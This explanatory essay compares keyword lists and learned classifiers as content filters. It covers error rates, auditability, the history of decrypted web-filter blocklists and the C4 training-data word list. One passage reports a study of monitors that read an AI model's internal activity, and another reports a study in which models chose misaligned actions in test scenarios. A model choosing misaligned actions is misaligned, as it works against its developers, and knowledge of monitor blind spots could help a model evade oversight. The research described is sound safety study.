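# Rule-based and learned content filters: auditability, recall and what their history means for AI safeguards

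## What a content filter does and how its mistakes are counted

A content filter is a program that decides whether to allow each item it receives, block it or send it to a person for review. The item may be an email, a post, a document or an AI model's answer. Email providers use content filters against spam, social media companies use them against hate speech, and AI companies use them to keep chatbots from giving out dangerous instructions. Some filters apply rules that a person can read. Others apply a statistical model fitted to examples, which nobody can read the way they would read a rule. The statistical filters usually catch more, and people in the field have long asked whether a filter that people can read must catch less than one they cannot.

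Ofcom, the British communications regulator, recommended in its statement of 16 November, *Online Safety* (2026), that certain online services use two methods to detect child sexual abuse images. One compares each upload with digital fingerprints of images already known to be illegal. The other tries to recognise images that nobody has identified before. A service can explain a fingerprint match fairly easily and will have more trouble explaining a program's judgement of a new image, but fingerprint matching could not have caught that image.

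### Rules and classifiers

A rule-based filter works from criteria that people write, or at least approve, in a form they can read. The simplest is a list of forbidden words, and more elaborate rules combine words. In the 1980s the Carnegie Group built Construe, a system to sort news stories by subject for the Reuters agency. Sebastiani's *Machine Learning in Automated Text Categorization* reproduces a rule of the type it used. The rule files a story under "Wheat" if the story contains "wheat" along with "farm", "commodity" or "tonnes". It also accepts "bushels" with "export", and "wheat" with "winter" if "soft" is absent. Anyone can apply this rule by hand and see which words decided the result. That makes such a filter easier to audit, meaning that an outsider can find out what it does and why it decided a case.

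A learned classifier is a model that scores items with parameters fitted to labelled examples. People label many posts as hateful or harmless, and a training procedure adjusts the parameters to make the scores match the labels as closely as possible, without anyone writing down what makes a post hateful. For *Automated Content Classification (ACC) Systems*, Winder, Marsden and Rotundo (2023) interviewed platforms and software vendors on Ofcom's behalf and found that these companies commonly hold billions of labels.

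According to Sebastiani, hand-written rules were the most popular way to sort text in practice until the late 1980s, and learned classifiers displaced them during the 1990s, at least in research. This was in large part because learned classifiers took less labour. Writing rules requires an engineer and a subject expert, and both are needed again whenever the categories change. Labelling examples is easier, because people find it easier to recognise instances of a category than to describe it in words. Platforms still have trouble with such descriptions, and told Winder and colleagues how hard it is to write policies that define a harm precisely.

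Both methods miss some abuse. *The History of Automated Text Moderation* (2023) gives the example of the insult "your brain is a bowl of jello", in which every word is harmless. A word list has nothing to match there, and the paper notes that the learned classifiers of the mid-2010s were bad at such cases too.

### The four outcomes

Target items are the items that a filter exists to catch. Since each item either is or is not a target, and the filter either flags it or does not, there are four possible outcomes. A true positive (TP) is a target item that the filter flags, and a false positive (FP) is a harmless item that it flags. A false negative (FN) is a target item that it misses. A true negative (TN) is a harmless item that it leaves alone. Four rates follow from these counts:

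- **Precision** = TP / (TP + FP), the share of flagged items that really are target items.
- **Recall** = TP / (TP + FN), the share of all target items that the filter catches.
- **False positive rate** = FP / (FP + TN), the share of all harmless items that the filter flags.
- **Base rate** = (TP + FN) / (TP + FP + FN + TN), the share of target items in everything the filter sees.

The first three match the definitions in Ofcom's glossary for companies that build detection tools. Precision is easy to confuse with the false positive rate because both involve false positives, but precision is a share of all flagged items, while the false positive rate is a share of all harmless items. A filter with a 5% false positive rate can therefore have a precision far below 95%. If harmless items vastly outnumber target items, 5% of the harmless ones can far outnumber the items the filter correctly catches.

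A learned classifier produces a score, so somebody has to choose the threshold above which the filter acts. *Email Spam Filtering* (Cormack, 2008) describes many spam filters as working this way internally, sometimes with a setting that users can adjust. Raising the threshold makes the filter flag fewer items, so recall falls or stays the same, and precision usually rises. A plain word list has no threshold, because a message either contains a listed word or does not. Its owners can change what it flags only by adding or removing words.

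Where to put the threshold depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. In email, Cormack considers losing a good message generally worse than letting spam through, and gives the example of a note from one's spouse to come home right away. On social media, people disagree more about how to weigh the two mistakes. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, treat each false positive as an interference with someone's freedom of expression and each false negative as a failure to protect people from discriminatory content.

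The Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms, requires companies to report "indicators of the accuracy" of their automated moderation. Read literally, accuracy is the share of all decisions that are correct. Wei and colleagues show why that is a poor measure. They built a filter from the ten words that best predicted toxicity in a simple statistical model, and ran it on 1.7 million comments from news sites, of which 5.9% were toxic. Its precision was 58% and its recall was 33%, so it missed two thirds of the toxic comments. Yet its accuracy was nearly 95%, barely above the 94.1% that a filter would have scored by flagging nothing.

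### A worked example

Suppose 1,000,000 messages pass through a service and 10,000 of them are bad, a base rate of 1%. A word list flags 3,000 messages and a classifier flags 9,500.

| | Word list | Classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Messages flagged | 3,000 | 9,500 |
| Bad messages caught | 2,970 | 9,000 |
| Harmless messages flagged | 30 | 500 |
| Bad messages missed | 7,030 | 1,000 |
| Recall | 29.7% | 90% |
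| Precision | 99% | 94.7% |
| False positive rate | 0.003% | 0.05% |

Many services would accept this classifier because it catches three times as many bad messages, even though about one in nineteen of its flags is wrong.

If only 1,000 of the million messages are bad and neither filter changes, the classifier still catches 90% of the bad messages, or 900. It also still flags 0.05% of the harmless ones, which are now slightly more numerous, so it makes about 505 false positives. Its precision is therefore 900 out of roughly 1,405, or 64%. The word list's precision falls only to about 91% because its false positive rate is much lower.

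The general formula, which *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) sets out for rare events of any kind, is

precision = (p × recall) / (p × recall + (1 − p) × FPR)

where p is the base rate and FPR the false positive rate. As p shrinks towards zero, so does precision, unless the false positive rate shrinks with it. The formula also explains why a precision figure means little without the base rate behind it. On a test set with equal numbers of bad and harmless messages, the same classifier would show a precision above 99.9%.

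*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) is the classic statement of this problem for programs that watch computer systems for break-ins. Axelsson showed that, under reasonable assumptions, the false alarm rate is the limiting factor for such a program, and that the rate it needs may be unattainably low. Erbacher (2022) returned to the argument in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* and judged that people in the field still had no clear understanding of how low the rate has to be.

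For the same reason, it is risky to move a classifier from one job to another. *Thoughts on child safety on commodity platforms* (2022) discusses a system for detecting abusive accounts, where perhaps 5% of accounts were abusive. Accounts of child sexual abuse offenders are probably rarer by orders of magnitude, so a classifier would need lower error rates to detect them with comparable precision.

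### Why recall needs a fixed point of comparison

Any filter can raise its recall by flagging more, so recall alone is not enough to compare filters. If the word list above also flagged a random 86% of the messages it would otherwise let through, its recall would rise to about 90%, the same as the classifier's. But it would then flag some 860,000 messages, of which only about 1% would be bad, and nobody would want to use it.

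A fair comparison of recall holds either precision or the false positive rate fixed. The table doesn't show which filter is better, because the word list has a precision of 99% and the classifier 94.7%. Comparing them fairly would require raising the classifier's threshold until 99% of its flags were correct, then recounting the bad messages it caught. If it still caught 6,000, it would have about twice the word list's recall at the same precision. If it caught only 2,000, the word list would be the better filter at that level of precision.

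The precision-recall curve plots a classifier's recall on the horizontal axis and its precision on the vertical axis, with a point for every possible threshold. A strict threshold gives a point on the left, with low recall and, for a good classifier, high precision. As the threshold drops, the point moves right and mostly downward. The curve ends where the filter flags everything, with recall at 100% and precision equal to the base rate. A plain word list is a single point on this chart. If a horizontal line through that point meets the classifier's curve further to the right, the distance is the recall that the classifier gains at equal precision.

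The curves of two classifiers may cross. Cormack makes this point with a related chart, the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots error rates without including the base rate. If one filter's curve lies above another's throughout, that filter is better in every deployment. If the curves cross, each filter is better at some thresholds, so a general claim that one "catches more" is too simple.

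Changing the threshold moves a filter along its curve but gives it no new information, so it cannot fix errors caused by missing facts. SCL's *Ofcom's Proactive Technology Measures*, a legal commentary, objects that automated tools have access only to the post and perhaps some other data from the platform, while for many offences the facts that separate guilt from innocence are found elsewhere.

How the two filters compare depends on which quantity one holds fixed. If the classifier kept 90% recall at 99% precision, it would match the word list's precision but flag about 91 harmless messages, against the word list's 30, so three times as many innocent senders would have a message blocked. Holding the false positive rate fixed is the stricter test for whichever filter catches more. Ofcom's *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology* (2026) makes the false positive rate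 the only mandatory metric for tools that detect terrorism or child sexual exploitation and abuse (CSEA). Its application form covers both rule-based and machine-learning tools. The British government published the resulting *Minimum standards of accuracy in the detection of terrorism and CSEA content* (2026) in September.

Even when two filters are matched on false positive rate, the comparison depends on which harmless items are counted. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) compares monitors that read an AI model's internal activity with a much simpler signal, whether the model refuses the request. At a matched false positive rate over all the harmless prompts, the monitors had no overall advantage. They did better when the threshold was set using only harmless prompts that contained alarming words. But one monitor's false positives had then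 mostly moved to a different kind of harmless prompt. At that threshold, it flagged 59% of the harmless prompts written in the style of a jailbreak (a prompt worded to get around a model's safeguards), while refusals flagged 4%.

Both filters also have to be tested on the same items. The builders of Construe, a filter with readable rules, reported 90% at the point where precision and recall are equal, which beat the best learned classifiers of the late 1990s. But Sebastiani points out that nobody tested another classifier on the same stories, and that it is unclear whether those stories were a random sample or a favourable one. The result is therefore weaker evidence than it appears that readable rules need not catch less.

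### What it costs to measure each rate

Precision is easy to measure because the flagged messages are already collected. An auditor can draw 500 of the classifier's 9,500 at random, have people label them, and estimate the precision to within about two percentage points.

Recall is expensive, because the missed messages lie among everything the filter let through. In the example, 1,000 bad messages are hidden among 990,500 unflagged ones. A random sample of 500 would most likely contain none of them, which would suggest that recall was 100%. If it happened to contain one, the estimate would drop to 82%. Wei and colleagues aim to estimate the share of bad items among the unflagged ones to within a fifth of its true value, with 95% confidence. With simple random sampling, the number of labels this takes is roughly

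n = 1.96² × (1 − q) / (0.2² × q)

where q is that share. Here q is about 0.1%, and n comes to about 95,000 labels. Cleverer sampling can reduce the number, but someone still has to search the unflagged messages.

People who label messages also make mistakes. Cormack cites a researcher who carefully labelled the same 1,900 emails twice and changed three of the labels the second time, Hotmail users who misjudged 3% of their own mail in a study, and volunteers on a website who disagreed with one another about 10% of the time. When target items are rare, even a small rate of labelling errors can make recall look much lower than it is. If reviewers wrongly called 1% of the harmless messages bad, they would report nearly 10,000 missed messages on top of the 1,000 real ones, and the classifier's recall would appear to be about 45% instead of 90%.

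All of this applies to a word list too. An auditor can learn from the list exactly which messages it will flag, but not how many bad messages use other words.

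## What it means for a filter to be auditable

A filter can be easy to audit in one respect and hard in another. Auditability is how far someone other than the filter's author can find out what the filter does, why it decided a case and how often it errs. It has six parts, each with a simple test:

- Legibility: can a person read the criterion that the filter applies?
- Predictability: can someone who has studied the filter say in advance what it will do with a new item?
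- Traceability: can someone point to the element of the filter that caused a decision?
- Measurability: can someone estimate the filter's error rates on a sample of their own choosing?
- Repairability: can someone correct one kind of error without disturbing other decisions?
- Contestability: can a person whose item the filter blocked find out, object and get a fresh decision?

Repairability and contestability concern what people do with an audit's findings. They belong on the list because an error that nobody can correct or challenge will remain after the audit.

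Cyber Patrol, a program that parents and schools bought in the 1990s to keep children away from pornography, had a list of forbidden phrases that customers could view and edit. Haselton (2002), in *A Critique of Filtering*, describes how it blocked the web page of a friend called Frank because the list contained "ank", apparently short for "spanking". The list was legible, and the error was traceable to those three letters and repairable by deleting them. But the list was not very predictable, because a reader who sees "ank" has to think of every name and word that contains it to know what the program will block.

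The Brennan Center reported that the web filter CYBERsitter blocked a news item on Amnesty International's site after detecting the phrase "least 21" in a description of "at least 21" people killed or wounded in Indonesia. The cause is obvious once found, but hardly anyone would have predicted this block from reading the phrase. Even moderators who write their own rules misjudge what those rules will catch.

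### Transparency, explainability and accountability

Transparency means publishing something about a filter, which may or may not help an auditor. Cyber Patrol's owner published definitions of its 13 blocking categories but kept the list of blocked sites secret. Getgood (2002) wrote in *Cyber Patrol* that the company did so because competitors could copy a list that had cost thousands of dollars to build, and because a company devoted to protecting children would not publish "a directory of dirty sites". Parents could learn from the definitions what the company meant to block, but not whether the list matched. Haselton, who ran the anti-filtering site Peacefire, found Cyber Patrol blocking sites that sold tools and home repair kits.

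Explainability means giving reasons for a decision after the fact. Cyber Patrol did this too, by telling parents why it had blocked a site, but a stated reason is not always the actual cause. When Haselton presented the tool shops at a workshop, another participant asked whether they shared a numeric internet address with a pornographic site. Getgood replied that Cyber Patrol used to have a bug that could cause such blocks. If that bug was to blame, a parent who looked up the reason for the block would have found a category unrelated to the shop. Traceability requires the actual cause, which would have been another website on the same server.

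Accountability means that someone has to answer for the results. Getgood relied on the market for this, since customers could try the product for 14 days and were free to buy another. David Forsyth, who attended the same workshop, objected that anyone can tell whether a dishwasher works by looking at the plates, but it is difficult to tell whether Cyber Patrol works. Customers can only punish errors they can detect, so this kind of accountability depends on measurability.

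A readable filter can make its owner less accountable. Haselton noticed that when phrase filters blocked pages for absurd reasons, there was little controversy, because nobody at the company had chosen those pages. A company cannot use that excuse when it adds a particular site to a blocklist.

### Who does the auditing

Some auditors may be able to inspect a filter that others cannot. In 2002 the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania struck down a law that required libraries to filter internet access if they took certain federal funds. The Supreme Court upheld the law by six to three a year later, as Information Today's *Public Libraries Face Net Filtering Following Supreme Court Decision* (2003) reported. The lower court's findings of fact are still useful because they detail who could see what.

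Three leading vendors had lists of 200,000 to 600,000 web addresses that only the vendors could see in full. A library using one of their filters could still add or remove single addresses on its own copy, and the head librarian at Tacoma's main branch periodically searched the usage logs for pages that the filter had wrongly blocked or let through. For an operator like Tacoma, the filter was therefore repairable and to some extent measurable, but not legible.

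An outside researcher could check addresses one at a time on the vendor's website. Owners of blocked sites could do the same and ask for a new classification, but vendors did not generally notify them of a block, so they had to suspect one before they could object.

An appeals procedure is not enough to make a filter contestable, and a low number of appeals is poor evidence of a low error rate. Library users had a right to complain about blocked pages, but few did. The library in Greenville, South Carolina, had received 28 requests to unblock a page since August 2000, and Fulton County's received about six a year. The court attributed these low numbers to people's reluctance to ask, not to accurate filters, because it had found substantial overblocking in the same libraries. One witness said he would have been too embarrassed to ask a librarian to turn off the filter so that he could research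 treatment for his mother's breast cancer.

Judges and regulators can demand documents that others cannot get, but they may not be free to share them. One vendor, N2H2, sent a lawyer to the trial to object whenever testimony might reveal its trade secrets. The court described the vendors' methods only in general terms.

Even people with a formal oversight role could be kept from seeing a filter's blocklist. Cyber Patrol had a committee that met every few weeks to set blocking policy, and the Gay and Lesbian Alliance Against Defamation had a representative on it. According to CyberWire Dispatch's *Jacking in from the "Keys to the Kingdom" Port* (1996), the committee never saw the list. The Alliance had therefore not known that Cyber Patrol blocked a newsgroup about gay journalism.

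### Rules that nobody outside could read

These block lists show that using rules does not by itself make a filter auditable. Each entry was a simple rule to block a request if its address matched, but most people could no more inspect the lists than they could inspect a neural network.

Home versions of the programs stored the list in a file on the customer's computer, so encryption was the only obstacle to reading it. CyberWire Dispatch, an online newsletter, obtained decrypted copies of several lists in 1996. In *Plea For A DMCA Exemption*, Finkelstein later identified himself as the anonymous source. Cyber Patrol's list then had 4,800 websites and 250 newsgroups. Much of it was pornography, but it also included several feminist newsgroups, an archive on censorship and the site of a local group of National Rifle Association members. CYBERsitter blocked the site of the National Organization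 for Women.

CYBERsitter's file also contained phrase patterns. One line combined each of the words "gay", "queer", "homosexual", "lesbian" and "bisexual" with "society" or "culture", making ten forbidden phrases. Anyone reading the line could see, without running a test, that it would catch discussion as well as pornography. The strongest argument for legibility is that a reader could learn the company's policy from that line in a few seconds.

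In 1997 Haselton, an 18-year-old student, wrote a program to decrypt CYBERsitter's list, which took him two days according to McCullagh (1997). Brian Milburn, the president of CYBERsitter's maker, responded, "It's none of his business what is on that list". The same year, Finkelstein decrypted the list of X-Stop, which the public library in Loudoun County, Virginia, was about to install. Opponents used the results in a successful lawsuit against the library. After Eddy Jansson and Matthew Skala released a decryption program for Cyber Patrol in 2000, the company asked a judge for a restraining order against them, as Linux Today's *Cyber Patrol sues codebreakers (the AP story is *wrong*)* reported.

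The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 made it illegal to break the technical locks on copyrighted works. The ban took effect in October 2000, and the Librarian of Congress could grant exemptions every three years. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems* (2000) recommended only two, one of them for lists of websites blocked by filtering software. The office reasoned that quoting a list to criticise it could be fair use, that critics could not learn what was on the lists without decrypting them, and that nobody had offered evidence to the contrary.

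In the next round, opponents did argue that vendors already gave the public reasonable ways to find out what they blocked. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems* (2003) renewed the exemption anyway, finding the available information "too limited to permit comprehensive or meaningful analysis". But it excluded the lists in antivirus and anti-spam software after opponents warned of harm to those products.

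The exemptions covered only the act of decrypting. Distributing decryption tools was still banned, and vendors could still sue over trade secrets or licence terms. Finkelstein wrote that legal risk had driven him to quit in 1998 and that he would quit again without an exemption. The legal right to read these lists lapsed in 2006, after six years. The U.S. Copyright Office (2006) explained that the exemption's supporters had presented no new facts and that it had no evidence of anyone using the exemption in the previous three years.

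### What testing found and what reading found

Researchers could also measure errors without decrypting anything. Haselton took the first 1,000 names in an alphabetical list of .com domains and ran them through several filters. Cyber Patrol blocked 21 of the sites, 17 of them wrongly, and SurfWatch blocked 51, 42 of them wrongly, for precisions of 19% and 18%. If nearly all the sites were harmless, the false positive rates were about 1.7% and 4.2%. But there were 22 million .com domains, so even a 1.7% rate would mean several hundred thousand wrongly blocked sites.

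The estimate for Cyber Patrol is rough because it is based on only 21 blocked sites. If those sites are treated as a random sample, they are consistent with a precision of about 8% to 40%. The sample was still large enough to test vendors' claims of 99% accuracy, which was Haselton's aim. The test did not measure recall, because he did not count the pornographic sites that the filters let through.

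After he published the first results, N2H2's filter BESS made no errors on those 1,000 domains, but in the next thousand it blocked 26 sites, seven of them wrongly. Anyone can repair a list one entry at a time, which also makes it easy to repair only the entries an auditor is known to check.

While reading BESS's list, Finkelstein also found an undocumented category called "LOOPHOLE", which customers could not switch off. It blocked translation services, anonymous browsing tools and Google's stored copies of web pages, because people could use them to get around the filter. A tester might have noticed that each site was blocked, but would have had trouble discovering that they formed a permanent hidden category.

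The decrypted lists did not show why an address was listed, so an auditor could trace a block to an entry but often no further. The court found that vendors sorted pages with both keyword searches and statistical classifiers, whose weights were usually set by machine learning, before people reviewed some or all of the results. Haselton concluded from the tool shops that nobody had looked at many of the listed sites, whereas Getgood maintained that people had reviewed all of Cyber Patrol's list. The shared-address bug would make both accounts partly right, since a reviewer could have chosen to block one site and unknowingly blocked others at the same address.

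### A classifier with published weights

A student with two free days could make CYBERsitter's list readable, but nobody can read a neural classifier's criterion, even if its developer publishes every parameter, or weight. Even a fairly small text classifier may have a hundred million weights, and a single weight does not usually correspond to a word or a rule. New America's *The Limitations of Automated Tools in Content Moderation* cites the researchers Maayan Perel and Niva Elkin-Koren, who argue that looking inside such systems would yield a mass of incomprehensible data and would not generally show how the systems reached their decisions.

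Published weights are still valuable to an auditor because anyone with suitable hardware can run the classifier on as many items as they like, without asking the operator or revealing which items they chose. They can measure its error rates on their own labelled sample, and they can change one word in a message to see whether the decision changes, which helps somewhat with traceability. Because their copy is fixed, the operator cannot quietly correct its errors on the test cases, as a vendor can with a list on its own server.

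The weights of a learned filter do not alone determine what it does. An auditor also needs the threshold and some assurance that the operator is running the same version. Even then, the auditor cannot work out the filter's precision in use without knowing the base rate in the operator's traffic. A learned filter is also harder to repair, because retraining it to fix one kind of error adjusts many weights at once and can change decisions about unrelated items.

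An open classifier can be easier to measure than a secret list, but harder to interpret than that list would be once decrypted. Which is more auditable depends on what the auditor wants to know.

### A list too long to take in

Suppose a company publishes a list of 5,000 forbidden terms. An auditor who spends five seconds on each term can read the list in about seven hours. The auditor will then understand every term but still have little idea which ones block the most content, which never match anything and which obvious ones are missing.

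Some entries also block more than a reader can tell from the list. Cyber Patrol cut the last three characters off the addresses it stored. To block one gay video site, it used an entry ending in "~cyb", which also blocked the Cyber High School and 16 other accounts on the same server. CyberWire Dispatch found that an entry ending in "~sha", aimed at a page about the occult, blocked 23 accounts at Carnegie Mellon University. Someone reading these entries would have needed a directory of each server to see which other accounts they blocked.

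A computer can make a list of blocked terms much easier to audit. If every term acts alone, whether a message is blocked depends only on whether it contains a listed term, which a search can check instantly. An auditor can also run the whole list over a sample of messages, rank the terms by how many messages each one blocks, and read the top fifty with examples. Someone with a search tool can therefore predict fairly well what the list will block, which would not be possible from memory.

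Auditing gets harder when rules affect one another. N2H2 sold a filter with "exception" categories. If a customer switched on the education exception, the filter let through pages that N2H2 had tagged as both "Sex" and "Education". In November 2001, 3.6% of the sites under "Sex" were also under "Education". Someone who found such a site under "Sex" could not tell from that entry alone whether a library's filter would block it. A set of 5,000 rules contains about 12.5 million pairs, too many for anyone to check for bad interactions by reading. An auditor can understand each rule in a long set by reading it, but has to test the whole set much as one would test a classifier.

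### Four filters compared

The scores below are judgements from the standpoint of an outside researcher, except for contestability, which is scored from the standpoint of someone whose item the filter has blocked. They assume the owners have published the word list, the rule set and the classifier's weights, and that the rules in the long set can affect one another. High measurability means anyone can run the filter freely, but measuring recall still takes many labels in all four cases. Contestability depends mostly on whether the operator notifies people and hears appeals, so the last row covers only how much the filter itself helps them argue their case.

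| | Short word list | Long rule set | Secret list | Neural classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legibility | High | High for each line, low for the whole | None unless someone decrypts it | None |
| Predictability | High, except for terms that match inside other words | Medium, and better with a search tool | Low, except for obvious targets | Low without running it |
| Traceability | High | High if the filter records which rule matched | Low, usually only a category | Low, though changing words gives clues |
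| Measurability | High | High | Medium, through slow tests from outside | High |
| Repairability | High | Medium, since a new rule may affect others | None for outsiders, high for the vendor | Low |
| Contestability | High, because the person can dispute a specific word | Medium, because the person may need help to find the rule | Low, because the person cannot see the entry | Low, because there is no stated criterion to dispute |

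## Keyword lists

A keyword filter works in four steps:

1. It normalises the text, usually by converting it to lower case. It may also strip accents and punctuation, or replace symbols with the letters they resemble, so that "$EX" becomes "sex".
2. It splits the text into words, or leaves it as one long string of characters.
3. It compares the words or the string with the list.
4. If it finds a match, it blocks the item, sends it to a person or replaces the offending word.

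Whole-word matching splits the text into words and compares each one with the list. Substring matching searches the text as a single string, so it finds a listed term even inside a longer word. *Taboo toponymy*, a post on the linguists' blog Language Log, calls substring matching much more dangerous. If the list contains "sex" and "ass", substring matching flags "Sussex", "class" and "asses" in the sentence "The Sussex class called the examiners asses." Whole-word matching flags none of them, so it misses the insult "asses".

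| Word | Substring matching | Whole-word matching |
|---|---|---|
| Sussex | Matches "sex" | No match |
| class | Matches "ass" | No match |
| asses | Matches "ass" | No match |

If a keyword list contains "ass", substring matching catches the insult "asses" but also flags harmless words such as "class" and "passage". Whole-word matching leaves the harmless words alone but misses "asses", because the list has only the singular. The list's owner can add the plural, but also has to think of every other form and compound.

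Normalisation can also create false matches. If the program removes spaces to catch "s e x", it turns "bus exit" into "busexit", which contains "sex".

### Scunthorpe

In April 1996 residents of the English town of Scunthorpe found they could not open accounts with AOL, an American internet provider that had just entered the British market, because the town's name contains the word "cunt". Smith (2016) reports in *What Made Scunthorpe Famous* that customer support told one resident that for AOL's purposes he now lived in "Sconthorpe". A spokeswoman told the local paper, "We have renamed the town in order not to cause offense", and said that technicians were working to remove the block.

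The rule rejected any text containing a certain string of letters. Anyone who compared the rule with the town's name could see what had gone wrong, without running a test or knowing anything about programming. People could also predict other errors. By 29 April, readers of RISKS Digest (1996), a newsletter about the dangers of computers, had pointed out that AOL's new spelling contained a French vulgarity and that the "am" in "America" was a Turkish one. Another reader recalled that Carnegie Mellon University had once ordered its computer staff to rename a command called "finger". The staff renamed it "where" and also changed a user's name from Paul Hilfinger to "Paul Hilwhere".

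The error is also easy to fix because the owner can add "Scunthorpe" to a list of exceptions without affecting any other decision. But each exception covers only one name on one company's list. Smith found that an AOL volunteer called Douglas Kuntz could not use his surname on the service, and that in April 2016, twenty years after the Scunthorpe incident, Facebook would not let a band pay to promote its concert in the town.

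Some companies knew about such errors and accepted them. In 2004 Google's SafeSearch, an optional filter for search results, was hiding the Sussex Archaeological Society. Google's Matt Cutts told a reporter that the company wanted the best trade-off of "precision, recall and safety", and that most people who switched the filter on did not mind it being conservative.

### Words with a second meaning

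Whole-word matching would have prevented the Scunthorpe error, but it does not help when a listed word also has a harmless use. In 2008 a news site run by the American Family Association automatically changed "gay" to "homosexual", and did so in a story about the sprinter Tyson Gay. According to Smith, the published story contained the words "Homosexual pulled way up, way too soon".

The same word caused trouble in 2025, when the US Defense Department ordered the armed services to remove web content that promoted diversity, equity and inclusion. The Associated Press obtained a database of more than 26,000 images marked for removal. *Pentagon flags 26,000 images for removal in DEI purge* (Copp, Baldor and Vineys, 2025) reported that one showed the Enola Gay, the aircraft that dropped the atomic bomb on Hiroshima. Several images of a dredging project in California were also on the list, apparently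 because an engineer pictured had the surname Gay. A photograph of army biologists seems to have been included because its caption mentioned recording the weight, size and "gender" of fish.

The reporters inferred these causes from the text attached to the images. It is unclear how much of the searching was automatic, since the Marine Corps estimated that a single civilian employee had identified at least 10,000 of its images. Still, a word search seems the only likely explanation for deleting pictures of dredging. The reporters could not explain why the database included "Deadlift contenders raise the bar pound by pound" or "Minnesota brothers reunite in Kuwait". If a word search did pick those out, the reporters could have quickly found the reason in the list of search terms.

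It is hard to tell from such cases how often a filter errs. Copp and colleagues found that the vast majority of the purge concerned women and minorities, so matches like the fish and the bomber may have been a small share of the 26,000. People remember absurd matches because they recognise them at once, but estimating precision requires a random sample.

### What a list misses

People learned early to get past word filters by replacing letters with symbols. If a writer has three ways to type each letter of a five-letter word, the word has 3⁵ = 243 spellings. Normalisation can reduce these to one, provided the programmer has thought of every substitution and no symbol is ambiguous. The digit 1, for example, can stand for "i" or "l".

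Accidental misspellings evade keyword lists just as well. In May 2020, when the British government adviser Dominic Cummings was at the centre of a scandal, Twitter's filter kept hashtags with his surname out of its trending topics. Language Log's *The Scunthorpe effect rides again* quotes a news report that #cummnings, #dominiccummigs and #sackcummimgs trended instead. The filter also removed the correct spelling from the suggestions shown as people typed, so Twitter suggested the misspellings, which helped them spread. All three misspellings still contain "cum", so the filter was probably blocking the longer string "cumming". Outsiders can often work out a hidden rule by comparing what it blocks with what it lets through.

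Coded language is harder to filter because the words or symbols also have ordinary uses. Smith's example is the eggplant emoji, which by 2016 had come to mean a penis. A list that included it would also block recipes. Codes also spread quickly. Smith quotes the video maker Tom Scott, who observed that once one pupil in a classroom knows how to evade the filter, all their friends will too.

Some abuse uses neither a listed word nor a code, like the insult about a bowl of jello. Normalisation can't help the filter catch it, and adding "jello" to the list would be absurd. These gaps help explain why the ten-word filter that Wei and colleagues built caught only a third of toxic comments, although a longer list would presumably have caught more.

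### The list that cleaned C4

Developers of language models also use keyword lists to filter training data. Google researchers made the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, or C4, a collection of English web pages, from an April 2019 snapshot of the web. Google used it to train the language models T5 and Switch Transformer. One cleaning step discarded every page that contained any word on a public list called the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words". The list was originally written to keep such words out of a search engine's suggestions.

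In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), Dodge, Sap and colleagues rebuilt the corpus with every filter except the word list. Their version had 395 million pages and 198 billion tokens (words and punctuation marks), compared with 365 million pages and 156 billion tokens in the official version. The list therefore removed about 8% of the pages but 21% of the text. The removed pages averaged about 1,400 tokens, more than three times the average for the pages that stayed.

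A rule that needs only one match would tend to have this effect. If each word on a page has a small chance r of being on the list, independently of the others, the chance that a page of n words contains at least one is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

If r is one in 5,000, a 430-word page has about an 8% chance of tripping the filter, and a 1,400-word page has about a 24% chance. Real pages differ because swear words cluster, but a long report on sexual health still has more chances to trip the filter than a short one.

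Dodge and colleagues examined what the list had removed by taking a random sample of 100,000 discarded pages and using a program to sort them into 50 groups by vocabulary. Only 16 groups, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others were about science, medicine, law or politics. This suggests that many of the discarded pages were harmless, although the 31% is not the list's precision, because the list was also meant to remove hateful and otherwise offensive text.

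The list did not affect all groups of people equally. Of all the identity terms that Dodge and colleagues checked, those for sexual orientations were the most likely to appear on discarded pages. When the researchers read a small sample of these pages, they judged 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" to be neither offensive nor sexual. They also used a statistical model to estimate which dialect of English each page was in:

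| Estimated dialect | Share of pages that the list removed |
|---|---|
| African American English | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% |
| Other | 7.2% |

The dialect model was fitted to tweets and census data and classifies a page by its words. Swear words may make a page look more like one dialect than another, which could exaggerate the gap. C4 would contain little African American English even without the list. The dialect's share of pages was 0.07% with the list, and the removal rates imply that it would have been only about 0.11% without it.

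Dodge and colleagues could measure this because C4's creators had published the list and the scripts that applied it. They switched off only the list filter and compared the results, so they knew that the list was responsible for every page that differed. They note that the makers of similar corpora, including the one behind OpenAI's GPT-3, had not released them. Nobody could have worked out the 42% figure just by reading the list, though a reader might have suspected a problem on noticing that it includes a slur which many Black speakers have reclaimed. A published classifier would have allowed the same comparison, but identifying the words responsible would have been harder.

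The researchers recommended against using word lists to filter web text for training. Some developers kept using the lists but changed how they applied them. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes a later corpus whose creators applied a word list to web page addresses. Accidental matches are less likely because an address contains few words, but the address may not indicate what is on the page.

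### A list that casts a wide net

Keyword lists do not always have low recall. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models behave worse because their training data contains so much about AI systems behaving badly. They trained one model on ordinary web text and another on text from which they had removed most discussion of AI. Their filter was a two-stage blocklist, with one stage for general discussion of AI and the other for negative portrayals of intelligent non-human beings, such as the murderous computer HAL 9000. It flagged 9.30% of the data for the main training phase and 7.88% for a shorter second phase.

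The researchers then gave both models scenarios with two possible actions, one of which was misaligned, or contrary to what the developers want. On questions drawn from articles and similar sources, the model trained on unfiltered text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, and the model trained on filtered text chose it 31% of the time. On questions drawn from textbooks, the rates were 40% and 22%. The blocklist must have caught enough of the relevant text to make a difference, but these results don't measure its recall.

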